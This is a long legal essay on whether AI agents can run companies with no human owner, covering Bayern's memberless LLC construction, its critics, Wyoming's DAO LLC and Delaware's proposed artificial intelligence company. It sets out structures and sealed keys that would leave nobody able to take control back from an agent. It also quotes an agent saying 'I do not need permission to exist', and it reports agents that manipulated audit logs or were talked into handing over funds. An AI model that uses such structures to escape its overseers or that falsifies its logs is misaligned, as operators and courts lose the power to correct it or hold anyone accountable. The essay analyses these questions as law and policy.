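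In *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021), Bayern extends this to all of a company's internal decisions. An operating agreement can provide that the company will follow a program's output. The decision-maker doesn't have to be intelligent, or even a program. Bayern writes that a dog could control an LLC if the agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger. The decision must be verifiable, meaning that someone can prove to a court what it was.

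The simplest rule for an AI agent would be to treat any message signed with the agent's private key as the company's decision. A signature is easy to prove, but anyone who copied the key could then direct the company as well as spend its coins.

The law professor Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that modern contract law enforces much vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can make this one as definite as necessary. An agreement that lets an agent rent servers and sell data storage would be easier to defend than one that lets it do anything.

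### Bayern's construction

The 2014 essay used a family example to explain the memberless company. Parents often put their assets into an LLC, and the operating agreement might give certain children thirty days after the last parent's death to become members. Until one of them joins, the company has no members but still owns the assets. Bayern asked what would happen if nobody ever joined.

By 2019, Bayern had developed this idea into a full procedure:

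1. A person, the founder, files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that the system runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC without members.

After that, the company acts on the program's decisions. If the agent rents a server, the company is the tenant. If the rent goes unpaid, the landlord sues the company. A company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default, so Bayern suggests that, at the outset, the founder hire a lawyer whose only power is to defend the company in court.

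In 2017, Bayern, Burri and colleagues examined variants of the technique under German, Swiss and British law. *In the Company of Robots*, a chapter on the technique in Bayern's 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*, states that any "natural or legal person" can be the founder. A legal person can be a company, so a memberless LLC could presumably found another one. In 2011, Maxwell imagined programs that order their own incorporation through web forms, and this would let them do so without a human signatory.

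### The 90-day rule

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes that states can adopt, published the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act in 2006 and amended it in 2013. By 2019, more than twenty states had based their LLC laws on it. Under section 701(a)(3) of the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members.

The 90-day rule need not end the company, because many of the act's provisions are default rules, which apply only if the operating agreement does not replace them. Section 110(c) lists the rules that no agreement can waive. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the 90-day rule. The founder can therefore write an operating agreement that lengthens or abolishes the 90-day limit, and the company can stay memberless for good.

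In 2014, Bayern acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight. The 2013 version of the act, which lists the mandatory rules in section 105(c), makes that unlikely. Bayern points to the act's official comment on section 701, which describes every ground for dissolution in that section as a default rule except dissolution by a court and administrative dissolution by the state.

Those two exceptions protect the public less than they seem to. Under the act, a court can dissolve a company only if a member applies, and a memberless company has nobody to apply. The state can still dissolve a company administratively. This constrains an AI agent, because its company has to keep a registered agent in the state and pay the state's fees, and it may run out of money.

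Some state laws go further than the uniform act. According to Bayern, Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default limit on how long it can stay that way, while North Carolina has dropped its requirement that a new LLC have at least one member. The ordinary purpose of these provisions is to allow shelf companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one.

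By 2018, Vermont had passed a statute for LLCs that use blockchain for all or part of their governance. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states had changed their business laws to accommodate companies run entirely by code. But Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

### Why one willing state is enough

American courts follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal organisation, wherever it does business. If a founder forms a memberless LLC in a state that permits it and the LLC rents an office in Texas, a Texas court will apply the law of the state of formation to a dispute over who may act for the company. Texas can still tax the company, require licences and hear lawsuits against it.

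A founder therefore needs only one state whose statute and courts accept the construction, so the argument is hard to defeat by citing hostile wording in any particular state. LoPucki, a critic alarmed by the prospect, agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that Bayern had shown how anyone could give legal personhood to an algorithm.

But the doctrine describes how courts treat ordinary companies. Bayern's claim that other states would recognise a memberless LLC is a prediction based on current law, and legislatures could make an exception if such companies caused trouble.

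### Scherer's reading of the statutes

The lawyer Matthew Scherer published the most detailed objection in a series of blog posts and then in an article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). As Bayern quotes him, Scherer held that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He relied mainly on definitions such as the one in New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an unincorporated organization of "one or more persons".

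Bayern replies that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC survive without members for 180 days or another period set by the operating agreement. If the definition does not end the company on its first day without members, it can't determine on which later day the company must end.

The New York provision is weaker support than this suggests, because its purpose is to give the last member's legal representative time to take over. An agreement that set the period at a thousand years would satisfy the wording but not that purpose.

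Bayern's argument about the uniform act is stronger. Scherer argued that states following the act require an LLC to be either member-managed or manager-managed, so a company without members or managers couldn't exist. But the act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed. A company run by software is therefore member-managed by default, and the requirement doesn't rule it out.

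Scherer also argued that an operating agreement could not change the rules on dissolution because the act does not expressly allow it. Bayern answers that the agreement needs no express permission, since it may govern the company's activities except where the list of mandatory rules prevents it.

He also rejects an argument based on pronouns. New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer took as a sign that legislators expected human managers. Companies have managed other companies under such wording for decades.

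Bayern has the stronger case on the text, at least in states that follow the uniform act. Scherer's better argument is about what legislators meant to allow. The drafters accepted companies without members, but they had in mind shelf companies and gaps between owners, where a human would soon become a member. Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from one that software runs indefinitely, but replies that Scherer's arguments from definitions would rule out both.

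### What a court would do

Scherer expected courts to reject a memberless LLC as absurd even if the law's wording permitted it. Bayern asks how the question would ever reach a judge. In his example, a robot's memberless LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours learn that a robot is behind the company and sue.

The neighbours probably have no claim, since nobody has wronged them. A court would also struggle to find a remedy. Undoing the sale would give the previous owner a house that has risen in value, only because she objects to robots. If the company ran an online service, the court might have to undo millions of past transactions.

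This shows that a court would hesitate to undo what had already been done, but it could let the sale stand, hold that the company had dissolved, and order somebody to sell the house and pay the company's debts. The founder's creditors or heirs would also have better grounds to sue than the neighbours. If the founder's withdrawal had no legal effect, the founder still owned the company, and they could try to claim the $40,000 gain and the rest of the house.

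Bayern adds that dissolution doesn't immediately end a company. It begins a period of winding up, which can take years and in which the company can still collect debts and sue. People who are not members, or even an algorithm, may carry it out. But a company that is winding up can only close its business, so this is of little use for keeping an agent in business.

His last argument is that a founder could break the rules by naming a false member. Operating agreements are private, so the state might never find out. An agent's company could run for a long time this way, but a false member is a poor basis for legal title, which matters most when someone challenges it in court.

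### Companies with powerless members

Bayern also argued in 2019 that the dispute over memberless companies hardly matters, because a company with members can serve nearly the same purpose. In one version, the founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each LLC is then the other's only member, and no human is a member of either.

Another version uses what political scientists call vetogates, obstacles that let a few people block a decision. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members. Any decision or change to the agreement requires 990 of them to take part and agree, and 20 accept a second payment to vote no every time. Eleven would be enough to block any vote, because only 989 members would be left to agree. The other nine are a reserve in case some change their minds.

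This arrangement gets less secure as the agent gets richer. If the company had $10 million, an equal split would give each member $10,000, and the 20 people paid to refuse would have as much reason as anyone to break their promise.

The simplest version keeps one human member who does nothing. In his Oxford post, Bayern writes that "it would take only one cooperating human being" to authorize functionally autonomous software. He doubts that the member's formal power to change the agreement much affects the company's viability.

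He is more cautious in his longer essay from the same year, where he calls a structure with one remaining founder "fragile" because, by default, the founder could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's gains. A company with one passive member is certainly lawful, so an agent can safely use it to sign contracts and rent servers, but it does not make the agent independent, however passive the member is.

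The founder can limit their own control to some extent, because the uniform act lets an operating agreement require an outsider's approval, or some other condition, before anyone amends it. A separate contract not to interfere would help only if someone were willing to enforce it.

| Structure | Who owns the company | Who could take control back from the program |
|---|---|---|
| One passive member | That member | That member, by rewriting the agreement |
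| 1,000 members with vetogates | The members | 990 members acting together, if enough of the refusers gave in |
| Two LLCs that own each other | Each owns the other | Nobody, if a court accepts the circle |
| No members | Nobody | Nobody, if a court accepts the founder's withdrawal |

### Has anybody done it?

No memberless LLC run by an AI has been publicly documented. One could exist unnoticed, since a company's founding certificate does not have to name its members. But crypto projects usually publicize such achievements, and a founder has little to gain from secrecy.

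Founders also have little to gain from the structure itself. They give away the business and, as Bayern pointed out in 2014, remain liable for their own negligence in designing the software.

The nearest real case is Manfred, an agent built by ClawBank, which provides financial services for AI agents. On 1 May 2026, ClawBank announced that Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio without direct instructions and obtained a tax number, according to JBizNews. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* (2026) quotes a statement by Manfred: "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." TradeBytes (2026) reports that the agent also has a bank account and a crypto wallet, and quotes ClawBank's Justice Conder as saying that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had formed its own corporation before.

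Filing a company's papers doesn't make the filer its owner, since lawyers and clerks do it for clients. Only a legal person can be a member of an LLC, although Claw Times writes that this one "belongs to the agent". The LLC's tax number also suggests that a human is involved. The Internal Revenue Service requires a private company applying for a tax number to name an individual as its responsible party, so a company with no owners and no human managers would have trouble completing the form.

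Other businesses sell agents "their own" LLCs while keeping a human owner. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* describes a process of about fifteen minutes in which the operator answers four questions, including who the beneficial owner is, and verifies their identity. The agents' LLCs sit under the operator's parent company and pass their revenue up to it. Giving each agent a separate LLC keeps one agent's mistakes from endangering the whole business, and the operator keeps every power.

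In Europe, Brensing (2026) reports that a pilot using limited companies to test legal personhood for AI is still under development.

A Delaware proposal of July 2026 would create a new type of company for agents. *Alternative Entities* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that a state committee proposed legislation to let companies test agents that oversee whole businesses. Norm Ai (2026), which is leading the project with the state, describes an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an agent would manage. At the agent's direction, the company could own property, take on debts and sue, but it would have a single member, either a person or another entity.

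Keeping that member is a retreat for John Nay, Norm Ai's founder. He co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an agent from running a company "with no human at the helm". *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), which he wrote with Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, repeats the point. Nay's firm would benefit from the new type of company, yet the proposal still keeps an owner above the agent.

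### Does the agent own itself?

If Bayern's construction works, no human holds legal title to the agent, and the company owns the server, the code and whatever is in the wallet. The agent's position is then much better than that of an abandoned trading bot, whose coins anyone might seize. If a thief copied the key and took the money, the company could sue to get it back, which none of the projects with sealed keys could rely on doing.

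The company is the owner, though, and the program that manages it is one of its assets. In *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern concedes that, formally, a robot cannot buy a house. He claims that software can have legal personhood "or a very close surrogate of it", meaning it can make contracts, own property and sue through the company. He does not claim that the software owns itself.

The program could own itself only if it and the company were the same thing. There is some reason to think they are, because after the founder leaves, the program makes all the company's decisions, and without the program the company would be only a name in a register.

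But the program and the company can separate. The company could replace the program with a better one and keep its name, bank account and debts. Someone could copy the program to another computer, and the copy would have no share in the company's property. If the company lost a lawsuit, a court might have the program sold to pay the winner, and it would then belong to the buyer. Because a court can sell the program to pay the company's debts, the program does not own itself.

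If the agent runs on a language model, the LLC may not own most of the program. The model's weights usually belong to the company that trained them, so the founder could transfer only the prompt, the memory files and the surrounding code to the LLC.

A company without members can still have people who take its profits. Under the uniform act's default rule, a member who withdraws loses the vote but keeps the right to any payments the company makes to its owners, so the founder has to give up that right separately. Bayern describes a memberless LLC that pays people who are "functionally and economically shareholders". That may be a sensible design for a charity or a shared service, but in an AI agent's company it would leave the operator with the agent's proceeds.

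The founder's influence also survives in the operating agreement. With no members, nobody can amend it, so the company might have to follow the founder's terms for decades. The agreement also has to identify the program. If it uses a hash of the code, even a small repair would produce a program that no longer matches the agreement. If it refers to whatever runs on a certain server, whoever controls the server directs the company.

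A founder could avoid both problems by letting the agent amend the agreement. That would give the agent more freedom than any other design here, but it would also let the agent admit new members. Strangers have already talked agents into giving away a prize fund and a wallet full of tokens. A stranger could also persuade this agent to make them the sole member, and would then own the company and everything in it, including the agent.

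## How the law treats an agent nobody owns

Almost no AI agent has a company of its own, so when one breaks a promise or loses somebody's money, ordinary law applies. American courts treat software as a tool of the person who uses it, so a contract made by an agent counts as its operator's. Qu and colleagues note that when software does harm, liability typically falls on its developers, deployers or operators.

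*Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) retells a case in which Air Canada tried to avoid this rule. In November 2022, a man in British Columbia asked the airline's support chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him to pay full price and claim the discount later, which was not the airline's policy. Air Canada refused the refund and told a tribunal that it could not be responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It found the argument remarkable and made the airline pay.

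Even EigenCloud, which promotes self-sustaining agents, concedes that without legal standing an agent is "perpetually an extension of the human who deployed it".

The coins in an agent's wallet normally belong to its operator, a person or company. A stranger's gift to the agent probably belongs to the operator too, because a program cannot legally accept gifts. If the operator dies, the heirs inherit the coins. Coins that nobody inherits have no owner, but in many legal systems the state can take them.

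### A broken contract and a missing operator

Suppose an agent has $100,000 in its wallet, and nobody has heard from its operator for a year. A small publisher pays the agent $30,000 in advance to translate a catalogue. The agent delivers nothing, and the publisher has to pay a human translator $38,000 for the same work. The publisher expected to spend $30,000 and has spent $68,000, so it has lost $38,000.

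The publisher can't sue a program, but it can sue the operator if it can identify them. The hosting company has billing records, and the exchange that sold the operator the first coins probably checked an identity document. A court can order both companies to hand over their information about the operator.

The publisher still has to serve court papers on an operator who has vanished. In 2022 a New York court let the crypto exchange LCX notify unknown hackers by sending a token, with a link to the documents, to the wallet that held the stolen coins. The publisher could ask to do the same, though the agent might be the only one to notice the token. If nobody responds, the publisher wins by default.

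If the operator has died, the publisher can claim against the estate, usually within a deadline of some months. But if the operator died before the contract was made, the publisher may have no contract with anyone, because under the traditional rule an agent's authority ends when the person it acts for dies. The publisher would then have to ask the estate to return the $30,000 and would probably bear the other $8,000 itself.

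Other defendants are less promising. The companies that made the language model and the agent's software made no promises to the publisher. Qu and colleagues mention a Florida judge who in 2025 let a product liability claim go ahead against a chatbot's developers, but that case followed a teenager's suicide, and courts seldom allow such claims for purely financial losses. If people who hold the agent's token vote on what it does, the publisher might argue that they are business partners, each liable for the partnership's debts. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on that theory against three investment firms that had put money into Lido DAO, which runs a service on Ethereum.

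With a judgment for $38,000, the publisher still has to collect. Its chances depend on where the money is and who can move it.

| Where the $100,000 is | Whom a court can order to act | What the publisher can expect |
|---|---|---|
| In a stablecoin | The issuer | A freeze, and payment if the issuer can cancel the coins and issue new ones |
| In ether, with the key at a wallet company | The company | A block on transfers; payment only if the company can sign without the operator's login |
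| In ether, with the key on a rented server | The hosting company | Full payment, once someone copies the key |
| In ether, with the key sealed in a TEE | The owner of the machine | Nothing, because the owner can only switch it off |

If the key is in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the publisher can see the money on the blockchain, but nobody within the court's reach can move it. Switching off the machine might destroy the only key. The publisher's best chance of getting the money may be to ask the agent for it.

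If the publisher collects, the remaining $62,000 still belongs to the operator or the heirs. Hu and Fangting imagine an heir who has the death certificate, the will and a court order but "no address to serve them to".

The publisher would be better off in one respect if the agent had a company, even one with no members, because the company would have a registered agent to accept the papers and a court could seize the server as company property. But a company pays its debts only from its own assets. If the agent had already spent all but $5,000, the publisher would get $5,000, whereas a human operator would personally owe the full $38,000.

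### LoPucki's warning

Bayern's critic Lynn LoPucki thinks companies without human controllers are dangerous. Bayern quotes him as writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of the memberless LLC.

LoPucki argued that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism. Fear of prison restrains the people who run ordinary firms, but a program has nothing comparable to lose. A company would also conceal the program, because customers and banks would see only a business name.

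He doubted that governments could prevent this. American states do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can quickly move to another state or country. The states also compete for registration fees, so a state that imposes strict rules loses business to the others.

Some later events support him. In 2021 Congress required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

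The argument about crime is weaker. Criminals already use shell companies with paid stand-ins as owners, so removing the last human would do little more to hide them. A company also needs a public filing and an address for legal papers, and its bank can freeze its account. A criminal agent that dealt only in cryptocurrency might be safer without one.

Bayern put off discussing the benefits and dangers of such companies, but pointed out that legislatures could repeal the statutes that allow them. LoPucki's point about competition is a serious objection, because one state that refused to repeal its statute would be enough to keep such companies available.

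### A limited identity for agents

Qu and colleagues propose giving a self-sovereign agent a legal identity for limited purposes. A court could fine it, order it to stop doing something, and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. It would not get the rights of a human. Their reason is that compensation requires somebody who holds assets and has duties.

They also see that if only the agent is responsible, an operator can have it do the harm and keep the profits. They therefore want courts to be able to freeze or seize the agent's funds, and want to keep "residual liability" for people who materially help to deploy the agent or benefit from it, especially if those people left out required safeguards.

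In the publisher's case, suppose the operator took $60,000 from the agent before disappearing, and the agent then spent the rest. With a company, the publisher would recover nothing. Under this proposal, the publisher could pursue the operator, who had profited.

The proposal still requires somebody to find the operator. Qu and colleagues themselves doubt that liability will deter people who release agents anonymously or out of ideology. An agent with a sealed key and no human behind it would also have no reason to post a bond, unless the hosts and shops it depends on refused to deal with agents that hadn't posted one.

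### What Wyoming allows

Since 2021, Wyoming has let a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) register as an LLC, partly so that courts would not treat its members as business partners who owe all its debts. A DAO is a group that makes decisions through smart contracts, usually by letting token holders vote.

*Forming & Operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (Dilendorf and Tabba, 2021) explains the rules as passed. Any person may form a DAO LLC by signing articles and delivering them to the state, without having to become a member. As usual in company law, a "person" can be another company, so the members need not be human. But every DAO LLC must have a registered agent in Wyoming.

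The articles can provide for management by an algorithm, but only if the underlying smart contracts can be updated. This excludes a program whose author has permanently given up the ability to change it, as Suzuki did with the contracts that link an agent's key to its neural network. The guide mentions no rule about who must be able to update the contracts. If only the agent could, the company would meet the wording of the requirement even though no human could change the code.

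The law also assumes that a DAO LLC will have members. If the last one leaves, that person or their legal representative has ninety days to name a new member. Wyoming's LLC law follows the uniform act, so Bayern's argument that an operating agreement can remove the time limit would presumably apply here too. In 2024 Wyoming added a separate legal form for nonprofit DAOs, which must have at least 100 members.

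### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The most detailed proposal for a company run by an agent comes from Delaware, which has more to gain from company fees than any other state. The law firm Fasken's review, *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), reports that company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away, and Delaware's Secretary of State has indicated that income from the new form is part of the reason for the proposal. LoPucki described this kind of competition. The legislature can take up the bill when it returns in January 2027.

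The terms are nevertheless stricter than those for an ordinary LLC. The 2 June draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) requires the single member of an artificial intelligence company (AIC) to sign the founding certificate under penalty of perjury and be named in it. The company must also have a registered agent with a staffed office in the state.

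The draft closes most of the gaps that Bayern found. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change this. One AIC cannot own another, so two AICs cannot be each other's only member. Creditors can ask a court to dissolve an AIC, whereas under the uniform LLC act only a member can apply.

The member also keeps all the operator powers. It can change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", take out profits and dissolve the company at any time. Applicants to the 30-month trial programme would have to swear that they can terminate the agent. TEE_HEE, whose makers could not open its wallet for a week, was more independent than an agent running an AIC would be.

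Supporters say agents will do business anyway and the law should be able to reach them. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach", while a ban would push agents offshore and onto anonymous networks. An AIC would have to tell customers that it is a test company, that the state does not endorse it, and how to complain.

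What a program knew or intended matters in fraud cases but is difficult to prove. Another part of the draft therefore presumes that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Fasken notes that nobody knows how these presumptions would work in practice.

### Does the form shield its owners?

The main objection is that the AIC would let people profit from an agent without paying for the harm it does. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, demanded Delaware's documents on the plan because he was concerned that it could protect AI companies and their investors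 from responsibility for reckless acts. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) also quotes Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative who expects the liability shield to encourage people to use riskier models.

Spotlight Delaware reports that John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted the bill, replied that an AIC is "like any limited liability company". Patibanda-Sanchez said that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

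Zeberkiewicz is right that the owners of any LLC are not liable for its debts. But an ordinary LLC usually has human managers, who are liable for their own wrongdoing and can lose their jobs or go to prison. Fasken reports that, according to critics, these personal risks and conscience do much to prevent misconduct, in addition to the threat of lawsuits. An AIC need not have any human managers or employees.

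The draft also sets aside the rule applied to Air Canada. The member is not liable merely because the company was its "instrumentality", or under the law of agency, as long as the company had adequate capital when the harm occurred. The member loses this protection if it uses the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or lets the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

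The protection therefore depends heavily on the capital rule. Among other things, an AIC's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and an AIC with $100,000 owes the publisher $38,000. It needs more than $88,000, so it meets the requirement. If it loses $20,000 on a bad trade, it has $80,000 left, and the member must put in just over $8,000. The publisher can go to court to enforce this.

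If the agent causes $5 million in damage, the draft's capital requirement becomes important. It obliges the member to keep the company adequately capitalised, counting all liabilities, even uncertain ones. Taken literally, this would make the member pay in $4.95 million, leaving almost no liability shield. Yet the draft also states that the company's debts are solely its own, and Zeberkiewicz's comparison with ordinary LLCs suggests that he did not intend the literal reading. Until legislators clarify the wording, it is unclear whether the bill provides the shield its critics attack or the source of compensation its supporters promise.

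The remaining safeguards depend on the committee that admits companies to the programme and on the logs each agent must keep. Fasken notes recent reports of agents manipulating records and audit logs, so it is unclear how an inspector could trust a log an agent writes about itself.

### States that rule out AI personhood

Other states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to recognise AI, plants, land or bodies of water as legal persons, so a Utah river could not be given the legal personhood that New Zealand's Whanganui River has.

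These laws would block a claim that an agent is a legal person, but they don't prevent an agent from running a company. In Bayern's construction, the LLC is the legal person. If the founder formed the LLC in another state, a Utah court would normally apply that state's law to its internal organisation.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property or serving as company managers, and make humans or companies responsible for harm the systems cause. This would block memberless LLCs run by software, at least those formed in Ohio. It would also stop an agent from holding a bank account like the one claimed by Manfred, an agent that supposedly founded its own company there.

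### Who signed for Manfred?

Manfred's company, Aineko LLC, got its tax number in May 2026. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post from BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, says that "No human signed the founding documents." GovTech reported that Delaware's Secretary of State had earlier told the state's AI commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules.

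An Ohio LLC also needs a statutory agent, the state's term for a registered agent. The agent must be an Ohio resident or a business with an address there, and must accept the appointment. So a person or company had to agree to receive Aineko's legal papers, even if Manfred filled in every box. Claw Times identifies the human behind ClawBank as Justice Conder, the founder of Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio.

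The tax number is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. According to the IRS's *Employer identification number*, applicants must register an LLC with their state before applying, so the number did not create the company. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2025) describes it as nine digits that identify a business and reports a scheme in which people obtained these numbers only to file false claims for pandemic tax credits. Investigators helped prevent up to $3.5 billion in payments.

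Within weeks, Meow was offering this as a product. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company and Open Your Business Bank Account*, announced that Meow's customers could have an agent form a company and open its bank account in one conversation. Meow's LLCs for agents keep a human owner.

The IRS defines the responsible party as the individual who ultimately owns or controls the business, and applicants sign the form under penalty of perjury. If Manfred filled in Aineko's form truthfully, it named the human who controls the company. The IRS does not publish applications, so outsiders can't look up the name, but Conder is the obvious candidate.
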